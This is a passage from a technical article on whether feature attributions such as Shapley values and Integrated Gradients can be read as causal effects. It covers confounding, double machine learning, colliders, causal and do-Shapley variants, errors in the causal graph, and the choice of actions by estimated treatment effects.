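Monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade influence both advertising spend and renewal. The company spends more on customers who use the product heavily or had a recent upgrade, and these customers tend to renew anyway. Both features are measured, and advertising has no hidden confounder.

The model could have relied on usage and upgrades directly, but XGBoost favours simple models and advertising spend combines both causes in a single number, so the model used that instead. Dillon and colleagues consider this problem harder to notice than the one with bug reports because the conclusion sounds reasonable. A manager who would question a claim that bugs increase renewals will probably raise the advertising budget after reading that advertising increases them.

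Since the company has records of both causes, it can correct the estimate. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spend from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and use what is left of advertising spend to predict what is left of renewal.

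Suppose a group of customers have the same usage and upgrade date, and we would expect the company to spend $10 on each of them. It actually spends $12 on some and $8 on others. If the $12 customers renew no more often than the $8 customers, the extra money seems to have no effect.

To see why the method works in general, write $T$ for advertising spend, $X$ for the confounders and $\theta$ for the effect of one more unit of spending, and suppose that

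$$Y = \theta T + g(X) + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ can be any function and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero whatever $T$ and $X$ are. Among customers with the same $X$, the average outcome is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \theta\,\mathbb{E}[T \mid X] + g(X)$. Subtracting this from the first equation gives

$$Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \theta\,\bigl(T - \mathbb{E}[T \mid X]\bigr) + \varepsilon$$

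The function $g$ has dropped out, so the slope in the third step is $\theta$, however complicated the influence of the confounders was.

For advertising, the method gave a p-value of 0.85. If advertising had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up 85% of the time, so there is no evidence of an effect. This doesn't prove that the effect is zero, because the method estimates it only from variation in spending that the confounders don't explain. In the simulation, that variation comes only from a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, which is so narrow that the test might have failed to detect a modest real effect.

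Double machine learning gave the wrong answer for discounts. Dillon and colleagues controlled for all seven other measured features, and the method still estimated a large negative effect. The first step can't remove the influence of product need, because nobody recorded it. The part of the discount left after that step is still larger for customers who need the product less, and the third step attributes their lower renewal rate to the discount.

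*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to estimate how much each measured feature contributes to the confounding in a comparison. For advertising, this should point to usage and upgrades. But the method assumes that the data include every confounder, so it would not reveal product need either.

Sales calls pose a different problem because they affect renewal partly through other variables. In the formulas, each call directly raises the log odds of renewal by 0.035. It also adds 0.105 by leading to about one more interaction with the customer, and about 0.126 by increasing product need. A model that has interactions as a separate feature attributes most of the calls' effect to interactions. Double machine learning would produce the same error if interactions were among the controls. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its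 scores were closer to the true effect.

An analyst therefore has to control for a feature that influences both the action and the outcome, but leave out a feature that the action influences. The two can look equally redundant in the data. When in doubt, Dillon and colleagues generally prefer to control, because an unnecessary control tends to hide or split a real effect, while a missing one tends to suggest an effect that doesn't exist. This default is sensible for the company they simulated, but it can backfire if the control is a common effect, as in the breakfast example below.

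For a hidden confounder such as product need, the article's remedy is to measure it, or something closely correlated with it, or else to find or create some randomness. The company could offer discounts at random and compare renewal rates. If a full experiment is impossible, the authors suggest three ways to use partial randomness:

- Instrumental variables rely on a random nudge. A company that can't assign customers to a new product feature can email a random half of them about it. If the email affects renewal only by getting people to try the feature, a difference in renewal between the two halves must come from the feature.
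- Difference-in-differences relies on a staggered launch. The company compares the change in renewals where an offer has started with the change over the same period where it hasn't. The comparison is fair if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.
- Regression discontinuity relies on a cut-off. If customers qualify for an offer when their revenue passes $5,000 a month, those just above and just below the line should be much the same apart from the offer.

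### Consequences of the outcome

A model can also predict an outcome from its effects. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The estimate may be accurate, but adding a few points to a student's grade won't change how long the student studied. The causal graph has one arrow, from hours to grade, and the model predicts in the opposite direction.

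This mistake is obvious with grades but easier to make in medicine, where symptoms are often among the best predictors of a disease. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour would change the model's output but not the condition.

A model can mix causes and consequences without any visible sign of which is which. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, generated artificial data in which every direct causal influence had a strength of 1, and fitted a linear model:

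$$\hat y \approx 0.33x_1 + 0.32x_2 - 0.33x_3 + 0.34x_4 + 0.33x_5$$

All the weights are about one third in size, but only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are causes of the outcome $Y$. The weights fit a graph in which $x_4$ and $x_5$ are consequences of $Y$, and $x_3$ is another cause of $x_5$. In that graph, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5 - x_3$ are three noisy estimates of $Y$, where subtracting $x_3$ removes its influence on $x_5$. If all three are equally noisy, the best prediction is their average, which has this pattern of weights.

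Raising $x_4$ by 3 would raise the prediction by about 1 but leave the outcome unchanged. Raising $x_1$, a real cause, by 1 would directly raise the outcome by 1, but would raise the prediction by only $1/3$ if the other inputs stayed the same. The unchanged values of $x_4$ and $x_5$ are evidence that the outcome hasn't moved, which reduces the predicted increase. Adding consequences of the outcome to a model can therefore improve its predictions while making its responses to true causes less accurate.

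### A link created by a common effect

In this reading of the example, $x_3$ is neither a cause nor a consequence of the outcome, and isn't correlated with it. It improves the prediction because the model can use it to remove noise from $x_5$, so researchers call it a suppressor. They call $x_5$ a collider because arrows from two variables meet there. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes the simplest case, in which one measurement contains a signal plus a disturbance and another contains only the disturbance. The second is useless by itself, but subtracting it from the first leaves the signal.

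Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient has a blood glucose test for diabetes but has ignored the instruction not to eat breakfast. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this population, 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. The arrows run from breakfast to glucose and from diabetes to glucose.

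A reading of 130 means different things after different breakfasts. After a breakfast with a carbohydrate value of 20, the expected reading is 93 for a patient without diabetes and 133 for a patient with it, so 130 strongly suggests diabetes. After a breakfast with a value of 100, the expected readings are 125 and 165, so the breakfast is enough to explain the result. Applying Bayes' rule to these figures gives the predictions of an ideal model:

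| | Carbohydrate | Glucose | Predicted probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small breakfast | 20 | 130 | 99.4% |
| Only the carbohydrate value changed in the model | 100 | 130 | 0.04% |
| The patient actually eats the larger breakfast | 100 | 162 | 99.4% |

Conditional Shapley values for this problem are negative for large breakfasts, as if eating more protected people from diabetes. Increasing the breakfast value alone in the model's input makes the predicted risk almost vanish. But actually eating a larger breakfast would also raise the glucose reading by 32, leaving the prediction unchanged, and it wouldn't affect whether the person has diabetes. Lowering the glucose reading directly, for example with insulin just before the test, would lower the prediction, but the patient would still have diabetes.

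The breakfast example is also an exception to the advice to control for a variable when in doubt. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population, so a simple comparison would correctly show no effect. Using double machine learning with glucose as a control would make breakfast appear to reduce diabetes. Among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, because the food helps explain their reading.

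Suppressors are common in real data, according to Haufe and colleagues. They describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to detect an unusually high reading. Age then gets a score even though it is unrelated to the disease. They list LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that can give importance to suppressors, though for Shapley values this may depend on the value function. A search for the nearest accepted input produces a counterfactual explanation, so it may well recommend changing a suppressor.

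Scoring each feature by its own association with the outcome would avoid the problem, and breakfast would get zero. But it would miss features that matter only in combination, and it would not help with confounders, because library visits predict exam scores on their own. Martin and Haufe prefer to change the Shapley value so that it uses a causal graph to remove such links.

### When the model's response equals the outcome effect

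The economy in the simulation shows that a predictive model can sometimes answer a causal question. Zhao and Hastie explain when this happens by comparing two formulas. A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, shows the average prediction when every case in the data gets the same value for one feature:

$$\text{PD}(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[\,f(x_i, X_C)\,]$$

where $X_C$ stands for all the other inputs. This is the same as the interventional value function with only $x_i$ known. Pearl's adjustment formula, written for averages, is

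$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(X_i = x_i)\,] = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X_i = x_i, X_C\,]\,\bigr]$$

If the model's prediction is the true average outcome for cases with the given inputs, the right-hand sides are equal. The plot then shows the effect of setting the feature in the world, provided that the other inputs meet two conditions known as the back-door criterion:

- None of them is downstream of the feature, meaning that the feature doesn't influence them, directly or indirectly.
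- Together they block every back-door path, which is any path between the feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the feature.

Controlling for a confounder blocks the path that runs through it. But a path that contains a collider is already blocked, and controlling for the collider opens it. Zhao and Hastie draw a graph in which $X_4$ is both a confounder and a collider, so controlling for $X_4$ alone blocks one path and opens another. The analyst has to control for a second variable as well to block the newly opened path.

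Under the same conditions, the model's response for one person is an outcome effect:

$$f(x_i + \delta, x_C) - f(x_i, x_C) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(X_i = x_i + \delta), X_C = x_C\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(X_i = x_i), X_C = x_C\,]$$

This is an average over people with the same values for the other inputs, so a particular person may respond differently.

The two conditions help explain the subscription company's wrong estimates. The economy meets both. Discounts and bug reports fail the second because product need is missing from the inputs, and sales calls fail the first because they lead to interactions. Advertising meets both, since usage and upgrades are among the inputs and advertising influences nothing else in the model. The estimate for advertising was wrong because we assumed, incorrectly, that the model gives the true average outcome. Advertising and its causes nearly always move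 together in the data, so a model can predict renewals well for ordinary customers and still be wrong about what happens when advertising changes alone. A test set drawn from the same customers would not reveal this error.

When a feature does influence other inputs, partial dependence plots still show "natural direct effects", according to *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023). These are the effects of changing the feature while the other inputs keep the values they had before the intervention. A direct effect can have the opposite sign to the total effect. In data on house prices around Boston, prices rise with distance from the main employment centres. But when Zhao and Hastie held the other features of an area fixed, the model predicted higher prices close to the city. They suggest that people will pay for a short commute, but that city districts have disadvantages such as more crime.

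Zhao and Hastie also tried to estimate the total effect of air pollution on prices from the same data. They assumed that pollution did not influence the other inputs and that these inputs accounted for all the confounding. Three different models suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides up to a concentration of about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and fall at higher concentrations. They say that the assumptions are their own judgement and that the fall could still come from confounding. They recommend using such plots to suggest causal hypotheses, not to replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

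Reading a whole list of SHAP scores causally requires stronger assumptions than reading one plot that way. The interventional Shapley value treats each group of features in turn as known, so the back-door criterion would have to hold for every group. This requires that no feature influences another and that there are no hidden confounders. Income, savings and time in a job would hardly ever meet these conditions.

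### A gait clinic that reads Shapley values as causal effects

Some researchers use Shapley values to measure causal effects, after choosing the inputs with a causal graph. In *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments*, Schwartz, Steele and colleagues (2022) studied 9,504 patients, with a median age of about 10, at a clinic that analyses how people walk. Of these patients, 70% had cerebral palsy. The researchers drew a graph from medical knowledge, with 10 groups of variables and 23 causal paths. For each question, software used the graph to identify which variables to adjust for. The researchers then trained a model made of many small decision trees on those variables and took its Shapley values as the sizes of the causal effects.

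The graph affected which variables went into the models. To estimate how bone shape, strength and muscle control affect mobility, Schwartz and colleagues left out the way the patient walks, because it lies on the causal path from these impairments to mobility. They also left out the standard severity scale for cerebral palsy, partly because clinicians assign the level by watching what a child can do. The level may therefore be a consequence of the impairments as well as a sign of their cause. An analyst who cared only about predictive accuracy would probably have included both variables.

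The researchers checked one of their results against real treatment. Some patients walk with their feet turned in or out, partly because the shin bone or thigh bone is twisted. When the researchers plotted Shapley values against the amount of twist, each extra degree changed the direction of the foot by about 0.6 degrees for the shin bone and 0.3 for the thigh bone. In patients who had surgery to rotate only one of these bones, the corresponding figures were 0.7 and 0.3.

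This evidence is encouraging, but the surgery was not randomized, and few effects in medicine are as mechanical as rotating a bone to turn a foot. The comparison also used the slope of the scores rather than the scores themselves, which are near zero for any patient with an average amount of twist.

Schwartz and colleagues call Shapley values a principled way to quantify causal effects, but warn that they "do not necessarily predict changes associated with treatment". Suppose a twisted thigh bone turns a patient's foot inwards and a surgeon corrects the twist completely. If the patient then compensates by rotating the pelvis inwards by half as much as the correction, the foot improves by only half as much as expected from the score. A treatment may also change several variables at once. Some of the largest effects are of little practical use. Strength was one of the main causes of mobility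 in their model, but no available treatment is likely to increase strength enough for a large improvement.

The causal reading depends on the graph, which Schwartz and colleagues describe as a proposal that nobody can fully confirm or refute. A graph implies that certain variables should be unrelated once others are held fixed, and this can be tested against data. Most of these tests involved too many variables to be reliable, so the researchers ran only the simplest ones, which the graph passed. The graph leaves out some factors, including pain and cognition. The argument depends less on Shapley values than on the graph, since the researchers say that partial dependence plots and similar methods give more or less the same answer.

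The study's lead author later stopped relying on one set of scores to guide treatment. In *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)*, Schwartz and Georgiadis (2025) trained one group of models to estimate how likely the clinic's surgeons would have been to perform each of 12 operations on a patient, and another group to predict how the patient would change with or without treatment. They used Shapley values to explain the first group's estimates. A high score helps explain why surgeons would usually operate on such a patient, but the second group of models predicts whether the operation would help.

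## Can Shapley values be rebuilt to carry causal effects?

At the gait clinic, researchers used the causal graph to choose the variables for each model, then computed ordinary Shapley values. Others put the graph into the Shapley formula itself, so that a feature can get credit for changing other features. Most of the resulting scores explain the model's prediction rather than the real outcome. They are also still shares of a total, which is different from the effect of an action.

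### Setting a feature in the world

*Causal Shapley Values* proposes the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[\,f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,]$$

The value here is the average prediction after the applicant's real balance changes, along with everything it influences. Janzing and colleagues used a similar expression, but in theirs only the number typed into the bank's form changed.

This helps with the earlier hospital model, which predicts heart attacks from heart rate and doesn't use obesity as an input. If excess weight speeds up the heart, setting a patient's weight changes the prediction, so obesity gets some credit. If a third condition causes both obesity and a fast heart rate, obesity gets no credit, whereas conditional scores would still give it some.

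A contribution now has a direct and an indirect part. Suppose we have already set the features in a group $K$ and now set feature $i$, and let $R$ stand for the remaining features. The direct part is the change when the model reads the new value of feature $i$ while the features in $R$ stay as they were:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_K, x_i, X_R) \mid do(X_K = x_K)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_K, X_i, X_R) \mid do(X_K = x_K)]$$

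The indirect part is the further change when the features in $R$ respond to feature $i$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_K, x_i, X_R) \mid do(X_K = x_K, X_i = x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_K, x_i, X_R) \mid do(X_K = x_K)]$$

The feature's score splits into a direct part and an indirect part, each averaged over all orderings of the features. Interventional scores have no indirect part, because they leave out any influence of one feature on another.

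The earlier model $f = x_1$ ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$ in the data. Both features are 1, and the average prediction is 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, so that $x_1$ copies its value, setting either feature to 1 raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1, and setting the other afterwards adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a causal score of 0.5. The score for $x_1$ is entirely direct, and the score for $x_2$ is entirely indirect. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ instead, setting $x_2$ doesn't change $x_1$ or the prediction, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

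### Crediting the root cause

In 2019, Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use causal knowledge differently. They keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The method needs a causal order, which can be partial, and it gives the credit for an indirect effect to the earliest cause. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, only the order that starts with $x_2$ counts, so $x_2$ gets all the credit.

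The two methods also differ when neither twin simply causes the other. Each cell gives the score for $x_1$ and then the score for $x_2$:

| Why the twins match | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
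| Each influences the other | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When the features share a hidden common cause, the asymmetric version gives $x_2$ half the credit, although setting $x_2$ would change nothing. There is no causal order between the features to apply, so the scores are the same as the conditional ones.

*Causal Shapley Values* compares the methods on a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional scores attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, even though 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric scores put most of the weight on the season, and causal scores divided it between season and temperature. The paper prefers the causal scores because they seem closer to how people explain events,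 but it leaves testing this to future user studies. The comparison doesn't test whether any of the scores would help someone choose an action.

Asymmetric scores can also change when the data and the model stay the same. In the earlier model that multiplies two independent features with means of 0, each feature scores 1/2 at the point (1, 1). If an analyst draws an arrow of zero strength from $x_1$ to $x_2$, the asymmetric method must reveal $x_1$ first. Knowing only that $x_1 = 1$ leaves the expected product at 0, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. The causal scores stay at 1/2 each. *Causal Shapley Values* demonstrates a similar change with a model that returns 1 when two yes-or-no inputs differ.

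### Why a share of the credit is not an effect

Suppose again that $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 moves $x_1$ from 0 to 1 as well, so the prediction rises by 1. The causal score for $x_2$ is only 0.5, because the other half of the credit goes to $x_1$.

The asymmetric score for $x_2$ is 1, which matches its effect. The score for $x_1$ is 0, even though moving $x_1$ directly from 0 to 1 would also raise the prediction by 1. The two effects add up to 2, but the scores must add up to 1, the gap between the prediction and the average, so no method that divides this gap can give both effects correctly. A method that estimates the effect of each action separately, as the Causal Attribution Score of Georgiades and Varnava is meant to do, doesn't have this constraint.

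*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with an example about heart attacks. It compares a person with a body mass index of 30 who sleeps 5 hours to one with an index of 25 who sleeps 7 hours. Suppose each extra unit of body mass index raises the predicted risk by 1 percentage point on average, and each lost hour of sleep raises it by 2. These effects add up to 9 points, but the first person's predicted risk might be 11 points higher because the two risks reinforce each other. An attribution has to divide all 11 points, perhaps into 6.5 for body mass index and 4.5 for sleep. The 4.5 points are not the reduction the first person could expect from sleeping longer, because that reduction depends on how much of the combined effect would disappear. Sun and colleagues say their method is for this kind of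 attribution, not for estimating causal effects.

A method can also correctly identify the cause of a decision without identifying a single change that would reverse it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else. The bank rejects Alice, who has a poor credit score. SHAP tends to attribute the rejection about equally to her gender and her credit score, although the bank never looked at her score. The paper's own method correctly attributes it to her gender, but it needs a fitted causal model that can simulate what would have happened in other circumstances. Even then, the attribution doesn't give Alice a single change that would work, because the bank would still have rejected her with a better score, and it would also have rejected a man with her score.

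### Explaining the prediction or the outcome

Causal and asymmetric Shapley values, as first proposed, explain the model's prediction. To explain the outcome, Jung and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values in 2022, which use

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,]$$

Sun and colleagues point out that the main difference from causal Shapley values is that the real outcome $Y$ replaces the prediction $f(X)$. The graph must therefore include $Y$, and the analyst must be able to work out the effects on $Y$ from the available data. Features get credit only for influencing $Y$.

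In the library example, neither visits nor tutoring influences the other, so the causal Shapley values equal the ordinary interventional ones. The do-Shapley values use the additional knowledge that visits don't affect the exam:

| | First student: visits | First student: tutoring | Classmate: visits | Classmate: tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley value | 0 | −4 | −12 | 0 |
| do-Shapley value | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
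| Outcome effect of two more | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The do-Shapley values no longer attribute the classmate's low exam score to library visits, because they explain the outcome instead of the prediction. But they still compare the classmate with an average. Since the classmate already gets the average 5 hours of tutoring, tutoring also gets a score of 0, even though two more hours would help.

The breakfast example shows the same difference between prediction and outcome. For the patient with a carbohydrate value of 100 and a glucose reading of 130, if we set breakfast first, the average predicted risk of diabetes stays at 15%, because the glucose reading rises too. If we set glucose first, the average prediction rises to about 38%, and setting the large breakfast then lowers it to almost zero. The causal Shapley value for breakfast is the average of 0 and −38 points, or about −19 points. Causal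 Shapley values also made large breakfasts look protective in Martin and Haufe's simulation of patients. The do-Shapley values for breakfast and glucose are both zero, since neither causes diabetes.

### Removing collider bias with cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe consider it a limitation that do-Shapley values give the glucose reading no credit, because the reading is useful for diagnosis. For someone choosing a treatment, zero is the right answer. Their own method, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context Shapley"), aims to show which features are informative about the outcome without the false links that colliders create. When feature $i$ joins a group $S$, its contribution is

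$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X_i = x_i,\, do(X_S = x_S)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\,]$$

The cc-Shapley method uses the observed value of the feature being scored but sets the others by intervention. Setting the glucose reading removes the arrows into it from breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer provides any information about diabetes and gets a score of zero. A high glucose reading still gets a positive score even though it is a consequence of diabetes, so a high cc-Shapley value does not identify a target for treatment.

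Confounding can also remain even if the school measures motivation and adds it as a feature. In half of the orders, visits come before motivation, and the classmate's 1 visit predicts an exam score 12 points below average. In the other half, the method has already set motivation, and visits add nothing. Visits therefore get an average of −6, although they have no effect on the exam score. If motivation were not measured, they would get −12, but Martin and Haufe exclude this case by assuming that there are no hidden confounders.

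The method was tested on 3,000 simulated linear systems, each with eight features and an outcome. The test measured how strongly one feature was associated with the outcome, first on its own, then with a second feature observed, and then with the second feature set by intervention. When the second feature was mostly a collider, observing it usually changed the association a lot, while setting it made almost no difference.

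The effect can reverse the sign of a real cause's Shapley value. In an artificial example where a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, Martin and Haufe predicted diabetes from BMI and two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective because the blood-sugar measures are colliders. The cc-Shapley values correctly linked a high BMI to a higher risk.

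They also used real measurements of eight proteins for which researchers had already worked out a causal graph. When they predicted the level of one protein, PKA, ordinary Shapley values gave another protein, PKC, a mixed or negative role. The cc-Shapley values gave PKC a slightly positive role, which agreed better with the simple association between the two proteins. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because a simple association can itself come from confounding. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it has to fit two models for each feature and each group of other features.

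### Changing one arrow at a time

Setting a feature changes everything that depends on it, whereas another group of methods follows influence along the individual arrows of the graph. Sun and colleagues describe one of these methods, Shapley Flow, as assigning credit to whole pathways from the root features, which have no causes in the graph, to the prediction. It needs the full causal graph. In their account, only root features can add credit of their own, and the features in between pass it on. Sun and colleagues propose a competing method, and they left Shapley Flow out of their experiments.

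Sun and colleagues' own method, DAG-SHAP, scores each arrow in a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a causal graph with no loops. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of the arrows that leave it. Setting an arrow fixes the value that one feature passes to another, or to the model, without changing the feature's other arrows. Arrows into a feature must be set before arrows out of it. In the example with twins, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting the arrow between them raises the prediction from 0 to 1. The arrow from $x_1$ to the model then adds nothing, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Sun and colleagues object to causal Shapley values because these would give $x_1$ half of the credit for a value it got from $x_2$.

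DAG-SHAP differs from the asymmetric version when features interact. In the multiplying model with the zero-strength arrow, the asymmetric scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$ because $x_1$ always comes first. DAG-SHAP allows the arrow from $x_1$ to the model to come last in one of three orders, which gives $x_1$ a score of 1/3 and $x_2$ a score of 2/3. These scores are closer to the 1/2 that each feature gets without the zero-strength arrow, but that arrow still changes the scores despite having no effect.

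Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on simulated data, on census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and on data about American wages. They compared each method's scores with a benchmark, and the table shows the average absolute error for neural network models:

| | Simulated data | Census income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
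| Interventional | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

The benchmark largely explains these results. It splits each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, and then computes asymmetric causal Shapley values, which is very close to DAG-SHAP's definition. The errors therefore measure how far the other methods are from that idea of fair credit, but not how well any of them predicts the effect of an action.

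### Scores tested against known effects

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, did compare scores with effects. Their method is a version of Integrated Gradients that first trains a surrogate model to predict each feature from its direct causes. As the inputs move from the baseline to the case, any movement that the surrogate can explain counts towards the causes, and the feature keeps the credit for the rest:

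$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha + \sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial x_i}\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, and the sum covers the features $j$ that feature $i$ directly influences. The first term is the direct part and the second is the indirect part. In the direct part, $\partial x_i/\partial\alpha$ is the change in $x_i$ that its causes don't explain. The basic version follows influence through one arrow between features, and an extension follows it through two.

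Michiels and colleagues tested the methods on randomly generated causal systems with 100 to 1,000 features, training a linear model on each. They knew the equations, so they could calculate how much the model's prediction would change if someone moved a feature from zero to its actual value. They calculated this for people with the same values on the other root features, which are features with no causes among the inputs. Then they checked how closely each method's ranking of the features matched the ranking by these effects.

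Causal Integrated Gradients had an almost perfect match for root features and the best match across all features. For root features, causal Shapley values came close but took much longer to compute, while ordinary Integrated Gradients and conditional scores did considerably worse. This kind of match is better evidence about interventions than agreement with another attribution method.

However, the test measured changes in the model's prediction, so it can't show whether acting on the top feature would improve the real outcome. It also covers only one action, moving a feature to or from the baseline. A feature that has causes of its own can score 0 even when acting on it would be useful. In the twin example, when $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the method gives $x_2$ a score of 1 and $x_1$ a score of 0, but setting $x_1$ directly would work just as well.

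Michiels and colleagues then looked for transcription factors, proteins that control gene activity. In simulated cells, their method was best at finding the factors that drove the cells' development. They also used data from real blood cells, some of which other researchers had treated with interferon-β, an immune signal. They took the causal graph from OmniPath, a database of known interactions between genes and proteins. Compared with ordinary Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, their method ranked the factors that respond to interferon much higher.

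Some of that advantage may come from the graph, which places transcription factors upstream of the genes they control. Michiels and colleagues checked this in the simulation, where every cell has the same graph but different factors drive different stages of development. Their method ranked the right factors significantly higher at all six stages, while DeepSHAP did so at two and Integrated Gradients at none, so the graph alone can't explain the result. The evidence for the real cells is less direct because the researchers did not experimentally alter any of the factors. They present the scores as a way to choose candidates for experiments.

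### When the causal graph is wrong or unknown

The main objection to all these methods is that people rarely know the graph, and errors in it carry over to the scores. These errors can be large. In the twins example, the data are the same whichever twin causes the other, but reversing the arrow changes the causal score for $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0 and its asymmetric score from 1 to 0.

Michiels and colleagues measured this dependence by changing a share of the arrows among the main transcription factors in the graph of their simulated cells. They then scored how well the method still found these factors, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 100 is a perfect one. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8.

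| | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added false arrows | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Removed true arrows | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed true arrows | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

False arrows did little harm, probably because the surrogate found no relationship between the features they connected and gave them almost no weight. This may not hold for two features with a hidden common cause. They are strongly related in the data, so the surrogate could give a false arrow between them a large weight. Reversed arrows did the most damage, which is a problem because an arrow's direction is often the hardest thing to learn from observational data.

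One reply is that an analyst doesn't need the whole causal graph. *Causal Shapley Values* requires only groups of features in causal order and, for each group, a judgment about whether its features are related because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. If they share a hidden cause, setting one feature doesn't change the others in its group, but if they influence one another, the others change as they would if we had observed the value. For the bike rentals, the paper puts the long-term trend first, then season, then weather, and treats the weather variables as influencing one another.

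If an analyst puts every feature in one group and assumes a hidden common cause, the method produces the interventional scores. If the analyst assumes mutual influence instead, it produces the conditional scores. Anyone who treats either version as a guide to real-world changes is therefore making an unstated causal assumption. A rough causal order of the features is an improvement when it is based on something certain, such as the fact that seasons affect the weather. But the method treats any remaining association between an earlier group and a later one as causal. If a hidden variable influences features in both groups, the earlier feature can get credit for an effect it doesn't have.

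Another reply is to learn the graph from data. In their 3,000 simulations, Martin and Haufe estimated the graphs with an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM rather than giving their method the true ones. DirectLiNGAM can work out the direction of the arrows if every relationship is linear, the noise does not follow a normal distribution and no confounder is hidden. The simulations met all these conditions, so success there doesn't show that the algorithm would work on medical or financial records. Martin and Haufe say that finding a valid graph is usually difficult and often takes expert knowledge.

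Existing knowledge can fill part of the gap, as OmniPath did for the blood cells. But Michiels and colleagues still had to delete 399 of 12,136 arrows because their method can't handle loops, although genes often regulate each other in loops. Databases also omit causes that nobody has recorded. When Michiels and colleagues removed one of a feature's two causes from their simulated graphs, the typical error in the indirect effects was about three-quarters as large as the effects themselves.

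In the library example, an analyst would need more than a correct graph of the recorded features. The analyst could know that neither visits nor tutoring influences the other and still get a causal Shapley value of −12 for the classmate's visits. The analyst would also need to know whether visits influence the exam score, and no algorithm could learn that from the school's records.

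## How can an action be chosen by its effect on the outcome?

A school that wants to raise exam scores can choose an action for a particular student without using feature attributions. It does need to estimate how much each available action would raise that student's score. It can then subtract each action's cost and pick the action with the best result.

### Estimating the effect of each action

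The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) of an action $a$, written $\tau_a(x)$, is its average effect on the outcome among people with characteristics $x$, compared with carrying on as before. If $c_a(x)$ is the cost of the action to a person with characteristics $x$, in the same units as the outcome, the best action for that person is the one with the largest $\tau_a(x) - c_a(x)$. If this difference is negative for every action, carrying on as before is best.

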